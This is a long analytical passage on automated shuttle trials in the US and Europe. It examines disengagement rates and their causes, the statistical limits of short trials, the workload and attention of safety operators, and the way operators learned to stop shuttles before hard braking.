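Disengagements are common enough for a trial to measure their rate well in a few months. The Treasure Island trial had 358 in 3,015 miles, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.11 to 0.13 per mile if the events were independent. Serious failures are harder to measure because a trial of this length may not contain any.

A statistical shortcut called the rule of three shows how much can be concluded when an event has not happened. Suppose that every mile carries the same small probability *p* of an injury and that the miles are independent. The probability of driving *n* miles without an injury is then

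(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*)

The largest *p* reasonably compatible with a clean record gives such a record a 5 per cent chance. Setting e^(−*np*) equal to 0.05 gives *np* = ln 20, or about 3, so with 95 per cent confidence the true rate is no higher than 3/*n*.

In the Treasure Island trial, a shuttle ran over a kerb during a demonstration run before the public launch, and another was in a low-speed collision a week later. Nobody was hurt in either incident, so for injuries *n* is 3,015 miles and the upper limit is one injury per 1,005 miles. At the planned 33 miles a day, that is about one injury a month. No city would accept that rate, and the true one is probably much lower, but the trial's mileage alone cannot rule it out.

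Injuries do occur in these trials. UDOT reports that an abrupt stop injured a passenger on the Utah shuttle.

One collision in 3,015 miles is also weak evidence of the long-run rate. The standard 95 per cent interval for a count of one runs from one collision per 540 miles to one per 119,000 miles. A second collision would have doubled the estimate, and the estimate would have been zero if a driver had been more careful at one junction.

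Longer trials would help. But to show with the same confidence that injuries occur less than once per million miles, a shuttle service would have to drive three million miles without an injury, about a thousand times the distance covered in the Treasure Island trial.

Even this calculation makes a short trial look more informative than it is, because it counts every mile as a new test. The shuttles drove the same 1.5-mile loop about 2,000 times to cover 3,015 miles. This repetition gives good evidence about the junctions on that loop in one autumn's weather, but much less about a street with different sight lines, or the same street after roadworks have moved the lanes. A software update also weakens the evidence, because the earlier miles tested a different version.

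The limit also applies only to a shuttle with an operator on board. A clean record could mean that the automation made no dangerous mistakes, or that it made several and the operator stopped the vehicle each time. Telling these apart would take a case-by-case review like the one in Munich. The Treasure Island agency broke its 358 disengagements down by month and cause, but its categories mostly describe what got in the shuttle's way, not how close it came to hitting anything.

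## Why operators had to intervene

Vehicles close to the shuttle's path led to 57 per cent of the 358 disengagements on Treasure Island, according to the Treasure Island Mobility Management Agency. Objects in the path led to another 16 per cent, and lost signals and fault codes together led to about 19 per cent. Six less common causes, including blocked stops, vegetation and weather, made up the remaining 8 per cent.

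Traffic lights were the most common cause of disengagements at UNC Charlotte. The North Carolina Department of Transportation's *CASSI at UNC Charlotte* (2024) attributes 45 per cent of the 267 disengagements to signalised junctions and only 18 per cent to other road users. Beep ran both services with Navya shuttles and used nearly the same list of causes, so much of the difference between them probably comes from the routes.

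| Recorded cause | Treasure Island | UNC Charlotte |
|---|---|---|
| Other road users | 57% | 18% |
| Detected obstacles | 16% | 5% |
| Signal loss and fault codes | 19% | 11% |
| Traffic signals | no such category | 45% |
| Blocked stops, vegetation and other causes | 8% | 21% |

Charlotte's route had four sets of traffic lights. Without the disengagements recorded at those lights, its shuttle would have averaged 0.24 per hour, compared with 0.34 on Treasure Island.

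### How each cause stopped the shuttle

The agency used the label "other road users" for vehicles close to the shuttle's path, and on Treasure Island these were often parked. These disengagements clustered outside a fire station where emergency vehicles parked and on a narrow residential street with many parked cars. A human driver would move over slightly and carry on, but the shuttle needed its operator to steer past.

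Detected obstacles caused disengagements in much the same way, except that the object was in the shuttle's path itself. The roadworks in early November probably caused several of these disengagements, all on one stretch of road.

In Charlotte, other road users were a common cause of disengagements only during the first weeks of service, before students returned to campus for the autumn term. More traffic should have caused more of these disengagements, so something else must have changed, perhaps where people parked or how operators dealt with passing vehicles.

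Vegetation caused disengagements because an overhanging branch reflects a laser pulse just as a solid obstacle does. The problem can be very local. *Mixed-Effects Model to Assess the Effect of Disengagements on Speed* (Grandhi, Gore and Pulugurtha, 2025) reports 22 disengagements from environmental causes on a single stretch of the Charlotte route in August alone, mainly because of overgrown plants. Charlotte recorded only 24 vegetation disengagements in its whole pilot.

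The shuttle had trouble at traffic lights because of communication faults. A radio unit at each junction broadcast the state of the lights and the time until they would change, and the shuttle used this information to decide whether to go. When the connection failed or the message was wrong, the shuttle sometimes stopped at a green light or stayed where it was after a red light had turned green. The operator then drove through manually and sometimes had to restart the shuttle's receiver. These errors kept the shuttle waiting when it could have gone, whereas the research van in Munich sometimes misread a red light as green.

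A lost signal usually meant that the shuttle had lost its satellite position, the correction to that position or its mobile data link. On Treasure Island this happened most often near a community centre. The operator drove manually until the signal came back, typically within one to three minutes, but some failures lasted longer and required a full restart of the vehicle.

Signal loss accounted for 8 per cent of Charlotte's disengagements, but it was the most common reason for suspending the service. It led to 19 of the 59 partial suspensions and one of the two full-day suspensions. The shuttle depended on an antenna on the roof of a university building. When the antenna malfunctioned, the operator had to park at the nearest stop, walk to the building, ask staff for access to the roof and connect borrowed equipment to the router, often to restart the whole system. In the first seven weeks,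 this took an average of about four hours a day. That average must cover only the days with a fault, because the shuttle lost 22 per cent of its scheduled hours in that period.

Nobody established why the signal failed. Beep suspected that the arrival of thousands of students had caused interference, while the state and the university suspected the shuttle itself. The failures became less frequent in October, and Beep dropped its plan to move the antenna.

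### Problems that ended the day's service

Some faults hardly appear among the disengagements because they took the shuttle out of service. Low batteries caused 17 partial suspensions in Charlotte but are not listed as a cause of disengagement. Air conditioning drained the battery on hot days. Beep's policy was to bring a shuttle back at 40 per cent charge, because between 35 and 20 per cent it would shut down, lose its steering and need a tow.

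Weather is even easier to underestimate, because the UNC Charlotte shuttle did not run in heavy rain or poor visibility. *UNC Charlotte Autonomous Shuttle Pilot Study* (Golchin, Grandhi and colleagues, 2024) counted only one disengagement due to weather in the whole pilot, but the state's report lists ten partial suspensions for bad weather. Grandhi and colleagues' finding that weather had no significant effect on the shuttle's speed likewise applies only to weather in which Beep was willing to run it.

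On Treasure Island, a rainstorm damaged one shuttle's lidar in late October. Replacing and recalibrating it took nearly a month, and that shuttle never returned to service. Neither trial shows how often an operator would have to take over in a snowy winter.

A service can also become much more dependable for passengers while its operator remains nearly as busy. August was Charlotte's worst month for both suspensions (20) and disengagements (59), and uptime averaged 76 per cent. In December there were only three suspensions and uptime reached 96 per cent, but operators still recorded 43 disengagements in about three weeks.

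### Drivers who would not wait

The shuttle's low speed could also create work for its operator. In Rochester, Minnesota, an EasyMile shuttle called the Med City Mover ran through the city centre at up to about 11 mph. Morris, Craig and colleagues heard that drivers were following it closely and overtaking it at crossings, so they set out to measure how drivers behaved around it (*Assessment of Pedestrian Safety and Driver Behavior Near an Automated Vehicle*, 2024).

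Over 27 days, the researchers watched junctions on and off the route and rode in the shuttle. For comparison, they also drove an ordinary vehicle around the same loop, copying the shuttle's choice of lane and its habit of turning right only on green, but travelling at up to the speed limit. Other vehicles treated the two very differently on the straight parts of the route:

| On straight stretches | Shuttle (191 stretches) | Researchers' vehicle (200 stretches) |
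|---|---|---|
| Vehicles cutting in ahead | 182 | 14 |
| Vehicles changing lane from behind | 279 | 9 |

The most dangerous manoeuvre was passing a vehicle that had stopped for a pedestrian, because that vehicle can block the overtaking driver's view of the pedestrian. At crossings without traffic lights, the researchers saw this manoeuvre 10 times in 55 crossings that involved the shuttle, and 5 times in 924 that involved only ordinary vehicles. The shuttle gave way to pedestrians more reliably than human drivers did, but the drivers behind it created a risk by overtaking when it stopped.

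Speed appears to be one reason operators had to intervene. Morris and colleagues showed 85 visitors to the Minnesota State Fair videos in which they followed either the shuttle or a white van until it stopped at a crossing, and asked whether they would wait or pass. When the vehicle ahead had been going 10 mph, 62 per cent chose to pass the shuttle and 56 per cent the van. At 25 mph, the figures were 49 and 44 per cent. Speed significantly affected people's choices, but vehicle type did not.

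Low speed and hard braking form a loop. Shuttles travel slowly partly because they may brake hard at any moment. Their slowness encourages drivers to overtake and cut in, and a car that cuts in too closely makes the shuttle brake. The study's measurements support the link between slowness and overtaking, but the evidence that these cars make the shuttle brake comes from an interview with one of its operators, who said they caused it to slow down or make an emergency stop. The study counted drivers' actions but not operators' responses, so it cannot show how many interventions began this way.

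A second operator, who worked in Virginia, told the researchers that most disengagements there involved double-parked cars and delivery trucks. Roadworks were another common cause, as were maintenance crews cutting grass or blowing debris off the pavement. These causes closely match those on Treasure Island, though two interviews are thin evidence.

### What people changed

Trial staff responded to recurring causes in several ways, and few of their remedies altered how the software drove.

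| Problem | Remedy | Who carried it out | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branches near the path in Charlotte | Trimming along the route | University staff | Surroundings |
| A difficult left turn at traffic lights in Charlotte | A detour through a car park, using right turns | The pilot's planners | Route |
| Low batteries in Charlotte | Two hours of charging at midday | State and university | Timetable |
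| Weak signal on Treasure Island | A second mobile network | Beep | Communications |
| A junction on Treasure Island where a car hit a shuttle | Lower speed and a zone with specially tuned sensors | Beep | Shuttle's settings |
| Badly calibrated lidar on Treasure Island | Recalibration, then a test loop every morning | Beep and the manufacturer | Equipment and routine |

Trimming branches was the clearest success. Vegetation was a common cause of interventions in Charlotte until the fifth week, when university staff cut it back. Golchin and colleagues report a significant drop afterwards. Trimming was surely easier than getting the manufacturer to program the shuttle to recognize which branches it could safely brush past. But plants grow back, and trimming one campus doesn't help the next town that tries the same shuttle.

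The other results were mixed. The second mobile network improved the connection on Treasure Island, but the shuttles still lost their signal near the community centre. Charlotte lost 14 hours of service to low batteries and another seven to charging problems, despite midday charging. The detour let the shuttle avoid a left turn, but the stretch that included the detour still had 82 disengagements, many from technical faults and lost signals.

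In Charlotte, the stretch with the most disengagements, between two stops at the student union, remained a problem until the end of the trial. Disengagements there reached a monthly peak of 28 in December, largely because of trouble at the traffic lights. The state, the city and the university had fitted four junctions with radio units so that the shuttle could cross them by itself, but this introduced a new way for it to fail.

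Beep's adjustments on Treasure Island are the closest thing in the table to a change in how the shuttle drove. Engineers create what the company calls a priority zone by tuning the sensors to detect activity in a place where people or vehicles often behave unpredictably. Beep added one at the junction where the collision had happened, to give the shuttle more room if another driver failed to yield. A wider safety margin can also mean more stops, which may give the operator more to do. Both trials recorded disengagements caused by something entering a priority zone, including nine in Charlotte.

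Beep also started checking each morning how well the shuttle's lidar readings matched its stored map. A shuttle could begin service only if its average score was above 80 per cent. The company reported no further problems with this measure, so the check may have prevented some interventions by keeping poorly calibrated shuttles out of service.

None of these remedies let a shuttle steer around a parked car. The US Department of Transportation's *Future automated shuttle deployments should incorporate route design features* (2025), which draws on North Carolina's pilots, recommends that cities work around the vehicle's limits with dedicated lanes and simpler surroundings to reduce disengagements.

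Treasure Island was undergoing a large redevelopment, and in December 2023 changes to the road layout forced the agency to pause the shuttle service. Operators could steer around a parked fire engine, but they could not make up for an outdated map. Mapping the route again would have taken too much time and money, so the trial ended early.

### Restoring service or preventing harm

Most of the recorded causes were things that stopped the shuttle from continuing. Both trials defined these events as cases where something "prevented autonomous operation" and the operator drove by hand until the automation could resume. If that is what usually happened, operators mostly took over to get the service moving again, not to prevent a crash.

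In Charlotte, 60 of the 267 disengagements, or 22 per cent, involved another vehicle, a pedestrian, an emergency vehicle or a priority zone, according to the counts that Golchin and colleagues give for each cause. A rough, pessimistic estimate would treat all 60 as real dangers. Lost signals and fault codes could also be dangerous, as technical failures were in Munich, and adding them brings the total to 90, or 34 per cent. The remaining two-thirds came mainly from traffic lights, vegetation, blocked stops and stationary obstacles. Some of the shuttle's halts in these cases may also have been risky, since drivers do not expect the vehicle ahead to halt at a green light, but the operator took over after the shuttle had failed to proceed.

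The same test is inconclusive for Treasure Island, where other road users alone account for 57 per cent of interventions. But interventions there clustered outside a fire station and along a street full of parked cars, which suggests that many of the other vehicles involved were stationary.

Grandhi and colleagues estimated that a disengagement cut the shuttle's speed on that stretch to about 45% of its usual level (a fall of 0.803 in the natural logarithm of speed), after allowing for road layout, weather, time of day and the number of stops. The takeover itself accounts for only part of this drop. Manual driving is slow, but a shuttle stuck behind a parked van would not have moved at all without its operator.

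Even so, Charlotte's labels, like Treasure Island's, do not show how serious an event was. The Town of Cary's *CASSI at UNC Charlotte Disengagement*, the public dataset for the pilot, has fields for each disengagement's time, place, weather, vehicle speed, cause and initiator, but none for its severity or for what would probably have happened without the operator. A delivery van parked for an hour and a car swerving into the shuttle's path could both appear as "other road users".

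The definitions also vary between accounts of the same events. In the public dataset, "Safety In/Out" means that the operator drove manually to avoid an emergency vehicle, while Golchin and colleagues describe it as trouble arriving at or leaving a stop. The dataset counts anyone outside a vehicle as a vulnerable road user, while their paper mentions children, elderly people and disabled people. Each category contains only one event, so the differences hardly affect the totals, but a reader relying on the labels could misunderstand what happened.

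Totals also depend on how researchers filter the data. Golchin and colleagues report 244 disengagements in their text, but their counts by cause add up to 267. They say they removed events recorded more than 50 feet from the route and kept signal losses only at junctions, which may explain the lower figure. The junction rule is hard to justify because a shuttle can lose its satellite signal anywhere.

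Beep supplied the underlying records for Charlotte, and on Treasure Island its operators entered the causes by hand. The company had a commercial interest in how its service looked, and the categories leave room for judgement. Recording a parked car under "other road users" places the cause outside the shuttle, but the same event could just as fairly be attributed to software that cannot steer around the car. Nothing suggests that Beep misreported causes to protect itself, and a technical failure tops the list in its own records for Charlotte.

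However, that ranking may partly reflect closer reporting. Beep kept separate reports on problems at the traffic lights, and the state used them to add events missing from the ordinary disengagement reports. No other cause had a second set of records, so operators could have failed to record other kinds of events without anyone noticing.

The most important omission is stops for pedestrians. According to the North Carolina Department of Transportation, Beep trained its operators not to switch to manual driving near pedestrians, cyclists or scooter riders unless they had to. Operators who saw someone approaching the shuttle's path were expected to press "STOP" on the touch screen instead, which Beep did not count as a disengagement. Only one of the 267 recorded events involved a vulnerable road user, although the campus was full of people on foot.

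That figure therefore cannot show how often operators protected someone. The Virginia operator interviewed by Morris and colleagues described using gentle stops mostly for pedestrians waiting at crossings, because the shuttle could not tell whether a person standing by the road intended to cross. Operators may have prevented some injuries by stopping early, even if they prevented very few by taking over the driving, but the disengagement logs record almost none of these early stops.

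## What operators did besides taking over

Disengagement logs leave out more than gentle stops for pedestrians. Operators also approved routine moves, restarted equipment, lowered ramps, answered questions and filled in forms. *Embodying driverless shuttles*, which draws on 25 video interviews with former operators in Switzerland, points out that the final reports of ten Swiss trials rarely acknowledge this work. In *Breaking Ground*, Mlynář, Nanchen and Ehrenzeller (2025) similarly complain that the published results of pilot projects in general often mention only in passing the practical skills those projects depend on.

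*Understanding Operator Influence in Automated Urban Shuttle Buses*, based partly on interviews with operators in Germany, divides the job into six roles: traffic controller and road safety educator, technician, "driver", psychologist, informant and supervisor. These duties compete for an operator's attention.

| Function | Typical tasks | When they come up |
|---|---|---|
| Approving | Confirming that the road is clear at stop signs, left turns and crossings | As the shuttle reaches the junction |
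| Rescuing | Steering around obstacles, restarting equipment, calling the control centre | Usually after the shuttle has stopped |
| Serving passengers | Answering questions, lowering ramps, helping wheelchair users | Mostly at stops, but questions can come at any time |
| Recording | Logging disengagements, faults and passenger numbers | After an event, a trip or a shift |

Operators had to do all of this in addition to watching the road. Rescuing the shuttle interferes least with watching, because an operator who is steering has to look where the shuttle is going, though passengers and paperwork must wait. Operators can usually put off recording until the next stop, but then they have to rely on memory. Approving is the most awkward to combine with watching, because the operator has to check the road and press a control within the same few seconds.

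### The working day

Two European studies show in detail how operators spent their shifts. *Exploring the operator experience in automated shuttles* (Ahlström, Weidel and colleagues, 2025) covers all eight operators in Linköping, Sweden, where EasyMile and Navya shuttles ran on a 3.7-kilometre route through a university campus and a suburb. *Experiences of the Safety Operator Role in the MultiCAV Project* (Flower, Calvert and Parkhurst, 2024) draws on interviews with six bus drivers who supervised an automated minibus in Oxfordshire, England. The minibus first circled a business park and later ran to a railway station, at up to 40 mph. It had an ordinary driver's seat and steering wheel, so taking over was much easier than in a shuttle, but the rest of the job was similar.

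The Linköping operators began their day at a depot in another city and travelled about 45 minutes to the shuttles. A lap took roughly 20 minutes, and operators could take short breaks when needed. In Oxfordshire, shifts ran from 7:00 to 18:30 with two half-hour breaks. Operators there also charged the minibus and cleaned its sensors and cameras, which other staff would normally do on a conventional bus.

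Operators had to help passengers with some tasks because the vehicles lacked equipment. Searcy and Good found that some shuttles had no automatic wheelchair ramp, no automatic system for securing a wheelchair and no audible stop announcements. On Treasure Island, the operator put out a ramp by hand. The time operators spent on passengers must have varied widely, because the Las Vegas shuttle carried about 22 people per hour of service and the one at the Wright Brothers memorial about 12, while the services on Treasure Island and in Charlotte carried about one.

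Operators had more data to record than the finished reports suggest. For the Treasure Island Mobility Management Agency, they collected all the operating data by hand, including the causes of disengagements, except for the shuttles' movement and location, which onboard equipment logged.

Operators' feedback could lead to repairs. The Oxfordshire minibus displayed icons for upcoming crossings and junctions, which the operator had to press in certain situations. One operator discovered that pressing them in the wrong order could make the bus brake harshly, leaving little time to react. He told Fusion Processing, which supplied the automation, and its engineers corrected the fault. The company's staff often rode along in the early weeks, and operators said talking with them helped clarify what the bus could and couldn't do.

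Operators in Singapore describe similar duties and reject the idea that they "sit there and do nothing", according to CNA's *Autonomous vehicle safety operators debunk misconceptions* (2026). Their responsibilities include giving feedback on the vehicle's performance and learning to drive with the steering wheel on the left, the opposite side from most cars in Singapore.

### When doing nothing means "go"

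A shuttle may wait until the operator approves, or it may proceed unless the operator objects. *Säkerhetsförare på autonoma bussar* ("Safety drivers on autonomous buses") by Anund, Weidel and colleagues (2021) reports that shuttles in Linköping used both arrangements on the same streets.

At certain junctions where the EasyMile shuttle had to give way, its operator had to confirm that the road was clear. If the operator forgot, the shuttle stopped before the junction, so a moment's inattention caused a delay. The Navya shuttle had no such programmed stop. It went ahead unless its sensors detected something nearby, and the operator had to be ready to halt it. If the operator wasn't paying attention, the shuttle relied on its sensors alone.

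The EasyMile shuttle depended more on its operator at pedestrian crossings than the Navya shuttle did. Its detection zones stayed the same size along the whole route, so it was no more sensitive to a person waiting to cross than to a bicycle at the roadside, and the operator had to stop it for anyone who wanted to cross. Engineers had given the Navya shuttle larger zones at crossings, which made it stop more readily there. But Navya shuttles in Cary and Koppl waited for approval at some junctions, so a shuttle's default behavior probably depended on how engineers set up each route as well as on the model.

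The Linköping researchers also measured where operators looked. In May 2021, each operator wore eye-tracking glasses for three laps near the start of an afternoon shift and three near the end. The researchers chose six places on the route and decided in advance which directions an operator needed to check at each one. On average, operators missed 21 per cent of the required checks to the left, 38 per cent of those to the right and 58 per cent of those behind the shuttle.

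Anund and colleagues treated the rear view as necessary, even in a vehicle that drives forward at 13 km/h, because cars that follow too closely or cut in can cause a collision or a sudden stop that makes people on board fall.

At one of the six places, the shuttle had to give way before turning right. Operators spent about a tenth of their time there looking at the shuttle's screen, perhaps because they used it to approve the turn. Averaged over the two sessions, they did not look to the right on 34 per cent of passes and did not look to the left on 30 per cent, which matters because pressing a button to confirm that the road is clear is of little use if the operator hasn't checked.

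These figures do not prove that operators approved turns blindly, because an eye tracker records only where the eyes point, and an operator may notice a moving car in peripheral vision. The published results also combine five operators who drove EasyMile shuttles with three who drove Navyas. With eight people and three laps, each percentage rests on only about 24 passes per session. The researchers did not match glances to individual approvals, which would have been the most direct way to test whether operators had checked traffic before approving a turn.

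### A tiring place to work

*Real-world observations and human factors evaluation of AV shuttle operations* (Fox and Martelaro, 2025) is an ethnographic study of shuttles that one company ran in several US cities. The Carnegie Mellon University researchers and their team rode on the shuttles, watched people at work and interviewed them about it. They analysed the physical and mental demands of each task using notes, interviews, vehicle logs, video and eye tracking.

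The operators' seats had too little cushioning and lower-back support, and the cabin layout forced operators to pivot frequently to see around the shuttle. The screen was at an awkward height, so they had to keep raising their arms to use it, which tired them and made their touches less accurate over time. Operators use the same kind of screen to approve moves and, in some shuttles, to stop the vehicle, so its placement affects oversight as well as comfort. The emergency call button connected operators to an overseas support centre instead of the company's own monitoring staff.

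At one site with complicated traffic, operators had to intervene often and described the work as mentally and physically tiring. Fox and Martelaro do not give an intervention rate or a fatigue score for that site, so their findings cannot show how many interventions are too many. They recommend better seats and a screen position that lets operators watch both passengers and the road without constantly turning.

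The European operators seemed much less tired. Those in Oxfordshire said a shift left them less tired than driving an ordinary bus did, and none reported trouble concentrating. Operators in Linköping rated their sleepiness on a nine-point scale before and after each shift for two months in 2023. About 1 per cent of ratings reached 7 ("sleepy, no effort to stay awake") or higher, even though operators had slept less than six hours before 27 per cent of shifts. Their stress ratings never reached the researchers' threshold.

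These results may be compatible with the American ones. The Linköping ratings covered sleepiness, stress and general fitness to drive, but not physical strain, so operators who felt alert could still have had sore backs. The Oxfordshire operators sat in a proper driver's seat and worked in short stints. They also gave reasons for feeling fresher that had little to do with automation, such as having fewer passengers and no cash to handle.

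### Choosing operators and covering their breaks

The European operators were also a select group. First Bus, which ran the Oxfordshire service, advertised the role at one of its depots and chose drivers based on their experience, collisions in the previous five years, complaints from the public and attitude to the trial. The six had driven buses for between 4 and 16 years. In Linköping, the employer picked bus drivers who were in good health and dedicated to the work. Ahlström and colleagues therefore describe their results as a best case.

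Before the Oxfordshire trial, its researchers reviewed earlier studies to list the aptitudes an automated bus operator needs. Many apply to any bus driver: awareness of the surroundings, concentration, friendliness to customers, resistance to fatigue and the ability to handle conflicting demands amid distraction. Because of the automation, an operator must also resume control quickly, keep up driving skills that are seldom used, switch confidently between modes, and trust the system neither too much nor too little.

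Selection and training were simpler than that list suggested. Flower and colleagues report that training took less than two days, with a session on a disused runway, a morning in a classroom and practice on the route. There was no formal test, but each driver had to complete at least two loops of the route. The manufacturers' course in Linköping lasted four days. Experienced bus drivers may need little more training than this, but they had already passed one selection process. Flower and colleagues caution that people without that background might need stricter selection and more training.

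Even after training, the Oxfordshire operators disagreed about what they were responsible for. Some felt wholly responsible for the bus while it drove itself, as they would on an ordinary bus. One thought the system shared the responsibility because it was in control. Another rated his contribution to the driving at two out of ten. Their trainer said clearly that the operator remained legally responsible, and the researchers recommend that future courses explain this better.

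Staffing also affected whether a service ran at all, because a shuttle that needs an operator has to stop when nobody can cover that person's absence or break. On Treasure Island, the shuttles completed 78 per cent of their planned runs. Vehicle faults and the suspension after a collision explain much of the shortfall, but the Treasure Island Mobility Management Agency also says that more operators would have reduced disruptions from absences and breaks.

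The Oxfordshire trial avoided this problem by usually putting two operators on the bus. One supervised the driving while the other helped and talked to passengers, and they swapped places. The planned stint was two hours. Operators found the work intense at first and switched to one-hour stints, but they went back to two hours within four days. Most later said they could manage longer. The arrangement used twice as many staff as an ordinary bus.

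Linköping's operators spent about 60 per cent of their working days on the shuttles and the rest driving city buses or trams. The researchers did not test whether this rotation helped, but it gave operators regular practice at driving, one of the skills they might lose if they only supervised.

### Busy enough to stay alert, or too busy to look?

Other duties might keep an operator alert. People are poor at watching for rare events, and Flower and colleagues cite research in which attention dropped after about 15 minutes. In the first Oxfordshire service, three operators said they took over two to four times per 12-minute circuit, or once every three to six minutes. They also pressed icons at crossings and dealt with passengers. None said they were bored. The researchers suggest that these interruptions and the company of a colleague may have made inattention less likely. They also suggest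 that operators might have supervised a more capable bus less well.

That hypothesis is reasonable but weakly supported. The six operators were volunteers who enjoyed the trial and wanted to take part in its next stage. The researchers relied only on interviews and did not measure how quickly anyone took over. The operators could also have been interested in the work and still missed things.

Mental activity does not necessarily keep a person ready to drive. *How to Make Sense of Bus Transit Automation* (Martelaro, Fox and colleagues, 2022), a policy brief, cites research in which people reacted more slowly the longer they had been disengaged from driving, however mentally engaged they were. If that holds for shuttles, chatting with passengers may prevent boredom without helping an operator react faster in an emergency, and manual driving would be more likely to help.

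Breaks may have done more than varied duties to keep the Linköping operators alert. During the eye-tracking sessions, their sleepiness ratings rose by roughly one point over an hour of continuous work. But the operators had breaks between sessions, and their ratings in the last session of the shift were not significantly higher than in the first.

On the other hand, extra duties may draw an operator's eyes from the road. In Linköping, operators spent 5 per cent of their time looking at the shuttle's screen and 3 per cent looking at a phone, which they used for some work tasks. They used the phone mostly at one bus stop, where it took up about 10 per cent of the time. Ahlström and colleagues interpret this as a sign that operators had attention to spare there and saved the phone for an easy moment. Yet on more than 80 per cent of passes at that stop, operators failed to look behind them, a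 check the researchers considered necessary.

However, the phone was probably not the main reason for the missed glances. Operators hardly used their phones on one stretch with a pedestrian crossing, yet they failed to look behind on about 90 per cent of passes there. Passengers were not the reason either, because the Linköping service carried none in 2021. These operators had more than a year's experience with the shuttles. They may have come to trust the sensors, relied on peripheral vision or kept their eyes forward to prepare for sudden braking.

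The evidence that extra duties distract operators is therefore also weak. In Linköping, operators did not check every direction even when there were no passengers aboard. Some duties probably help more than others. Having to give an approval is at least a reason to look at the road at a particular moment, whereas a passenger's question draws the operator's attention into the cabin.

None of these studies compared the same operators with and without the extra work. The Oxfordshire trial came closest to allowing that comparison, because First Bus eventually let operators choose whether to work alone or in pairs. Eye tracking and takeover times from both arrangements would have shown whether operators were more watchful when a colleague looked after the passengers.

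## How operators learned to act before the shuttle did

In Merrifield, Virginia, operators stopped their shuttle gently about three times for every time it braked hard by itself. Over seven months, the gentle stops became more frequent and the hard ones appeared to become rarer. Researchers at Virginia Tech, who had cameras on board, concluded that operators had learned where the shuttle would brake hard and were stopping it first.

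### Seven months of video

The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute fitted five cameras to the trial's only shuttle, four facing outward and one covering the cabin. A recorder also logged speed, position and acceleration. Hong and colleagues analysed the period from 21 October 2020 to mid-May 2021, when the shuttle was scheduled to run Monday to Thursday, 10 a.m. to 2 p.m.

Coders reviewed only part of the video. They looked at the events in EasyMile's monthly reports and at times when a traffic light changed while the shuttle was still crossing. For each one, they noted the apparent reason, the road users nearby and any effect on the people on board.

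The coders classed 41 events as safety-critical, meaning that someone needed more than an ordinary manoeuvre to avoid a collision, or that someone's safety was otherwise at risk. None was a crash. The count excludes any dangerous moment that did not appear in EasyMile's reports or the traffic-light data, because the coders had no reason to look at it.

The trial's timetable allowed for about 476 hours of service in the seven months, which gives a rough idea of how busy the operators were. But according to FFXnow's *Merrifield self-driving shuttle’s low ridership linked to glitches, Covid* (2022), a local news report, the shuttle was out of service half the time between its launch and February 2022, so the actual total may be nearer 240 hours.

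| Event | Number | Per hour, if the shuttle ran as scheduled | Per hour, if it ran half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft stop | 449 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Circumvention | 189 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Automatic emergency stop | 148 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| All three | 786 | 1.7 | 3.3 |

The shuttle at the Wright Brothers memorial had 2.2 disengagements per hour, which is within the range for all three types. This makes it a little more likely that EasyMile counted the same way at both sites.

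Hong and colleagues measured average speeds of about 6 to 8 mph, so the shuttle could have covered at most 3,800 miles. The combined rate was therefore at least 0.2 events per mile. If the shuttle ran for half the scheduled hours at 6 mph, the rate was at least 0.55 events per mile.

The study's own charts by location show far higher rates, probably because the researchers divided events by the length of each short piece of road, however often the shuttle drove along it. In *Evaluation Tool Kit for Automated Shuttle Transit Readiness of the Area*, Hong and Klauer (2022) plot events per mile on axes that run to 900 for junctions and 1,200 for the stretches between them. These can't be events per mile driven. The final report has a similar chart for safety-critical events, with an axis that runs to 90 per mile. At even half that rate, all 41 events would have happened in less than a mile of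 driving. The charts can still show which places were worst, but not how often an operator had to act.

### Soft stops where operators expected trouble

A soft stop from 12 mph takes about 11 seconds, so an operator has to predict an automatic emergency stop well in advance to avoid it.

People can often make that prediction because they understand what others on the road are about to do. In *Evaluation of Safety and Mobility Around Low Speed Automated Vehicle*, Sarkar, Sundharam and Grove describe a recording in which the Merrifield shuttle stopped abruptly in the middle of the road for a pedestrian who was talking on the phone. The driver behind had to brake sharply and then wait 15 seconds. They argue that a human driver would probably have read the situation earlier and not needed to brake so suddenly. They also found that the shuttle often braked for cars that cut in without creating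 danger.

Hong and colleagues give the operators' learning as the reason for soft stops, but they did not test it. Two trends moving in opposite directions are weak evidence that one caused the other. The pattern along the route is more persuasive:

| Feature of the road | More soft stops | More valid automatic emergency stops |
|---|---|---|
| Type of junction | Four-way stops | T-junctions |
| Lane markings | Unclear or missing | Clear |
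| Turning lane | Left | Right |
| Number of lanes | Three | Three |

In the first three rows, the shuttle braked hard more often where operators stopped it less often. The researchers suggest that operators paid less attention during right turns, which are easier than left turns. Right-turn lanes also had more safety-critical events than left-turn lanes.

Three-lane roads were an exception, since both kinds of stop were most common there. Drivers on these roads overtook the shuttle and cut in front of it, perhaps too suddenly for an operator to respond in time.

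The team could have better tested whether operators were replacing hard stops with gentle ones, because it had divided the route into 54 sections and knew when and where each event happened. If they were, soft stops should have increased most in the sections where automatic emergency stops decreased. The published results give changes by month and differences by place, but not how each place changed over time.

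### Other explanations for the trend

The rate of circumventions also appeared to rise, which is harder to explain by the operators' learning. An operator steers around a parked van whether the shuttle has stopped hard or softly, so replacing one kind of stop with the other should not change the number of circumventions. Either there were more obstacles or operators had become quicker to drive around them.

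The shuttle plausibly met more obstacles as the study went on, because the study took place during the pandemic. When the service began, passenger numbers at the metro station were at 10 per cent of their earlier level, according to FFXnow. If traffic then recovered, operators would have had more to stop for and steer around. But heavier traffic should also have caused more automatic emergency stops. If those really fell as traffic grew, something else must have reduced them, and early action by operators would have that effect.

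The season is a stronger alternative explanation. The study began in late October, and Hong and colleagues warn that falling leaves can set off unnecessary stops, so some of the early hard stops may have ended once the trees were bare. Workers also trimmed plants along the route and adjusted traffic lights to give the shuttle more time, though it isn't clear how much of this they did during the seven months.

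A later software upgrade probably played no part. EasyMile planned the upgrade to reduce unexplained emergency stops, but it came too late for the researchers to assess. FFXnow's *Merrifield’s self-driving shuttle will transport its final riders this month* (2023) reports that an upgrade eventually stopped the shuttle from treating every overhanging branch as an obstacle. Any fall in hard stops after the study could therefore be due as much to the software as to the operators.

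The data are also thin. Hong and colleagues studied one vehicle on a limited timetable and report only descriptive statistics, so they do not estimate how easily chance could have produced the trends. Their coding scheme does not record which operator was on duty, and one cautious new operator could have raised the rate of soft stops even if nobody had learned anything.

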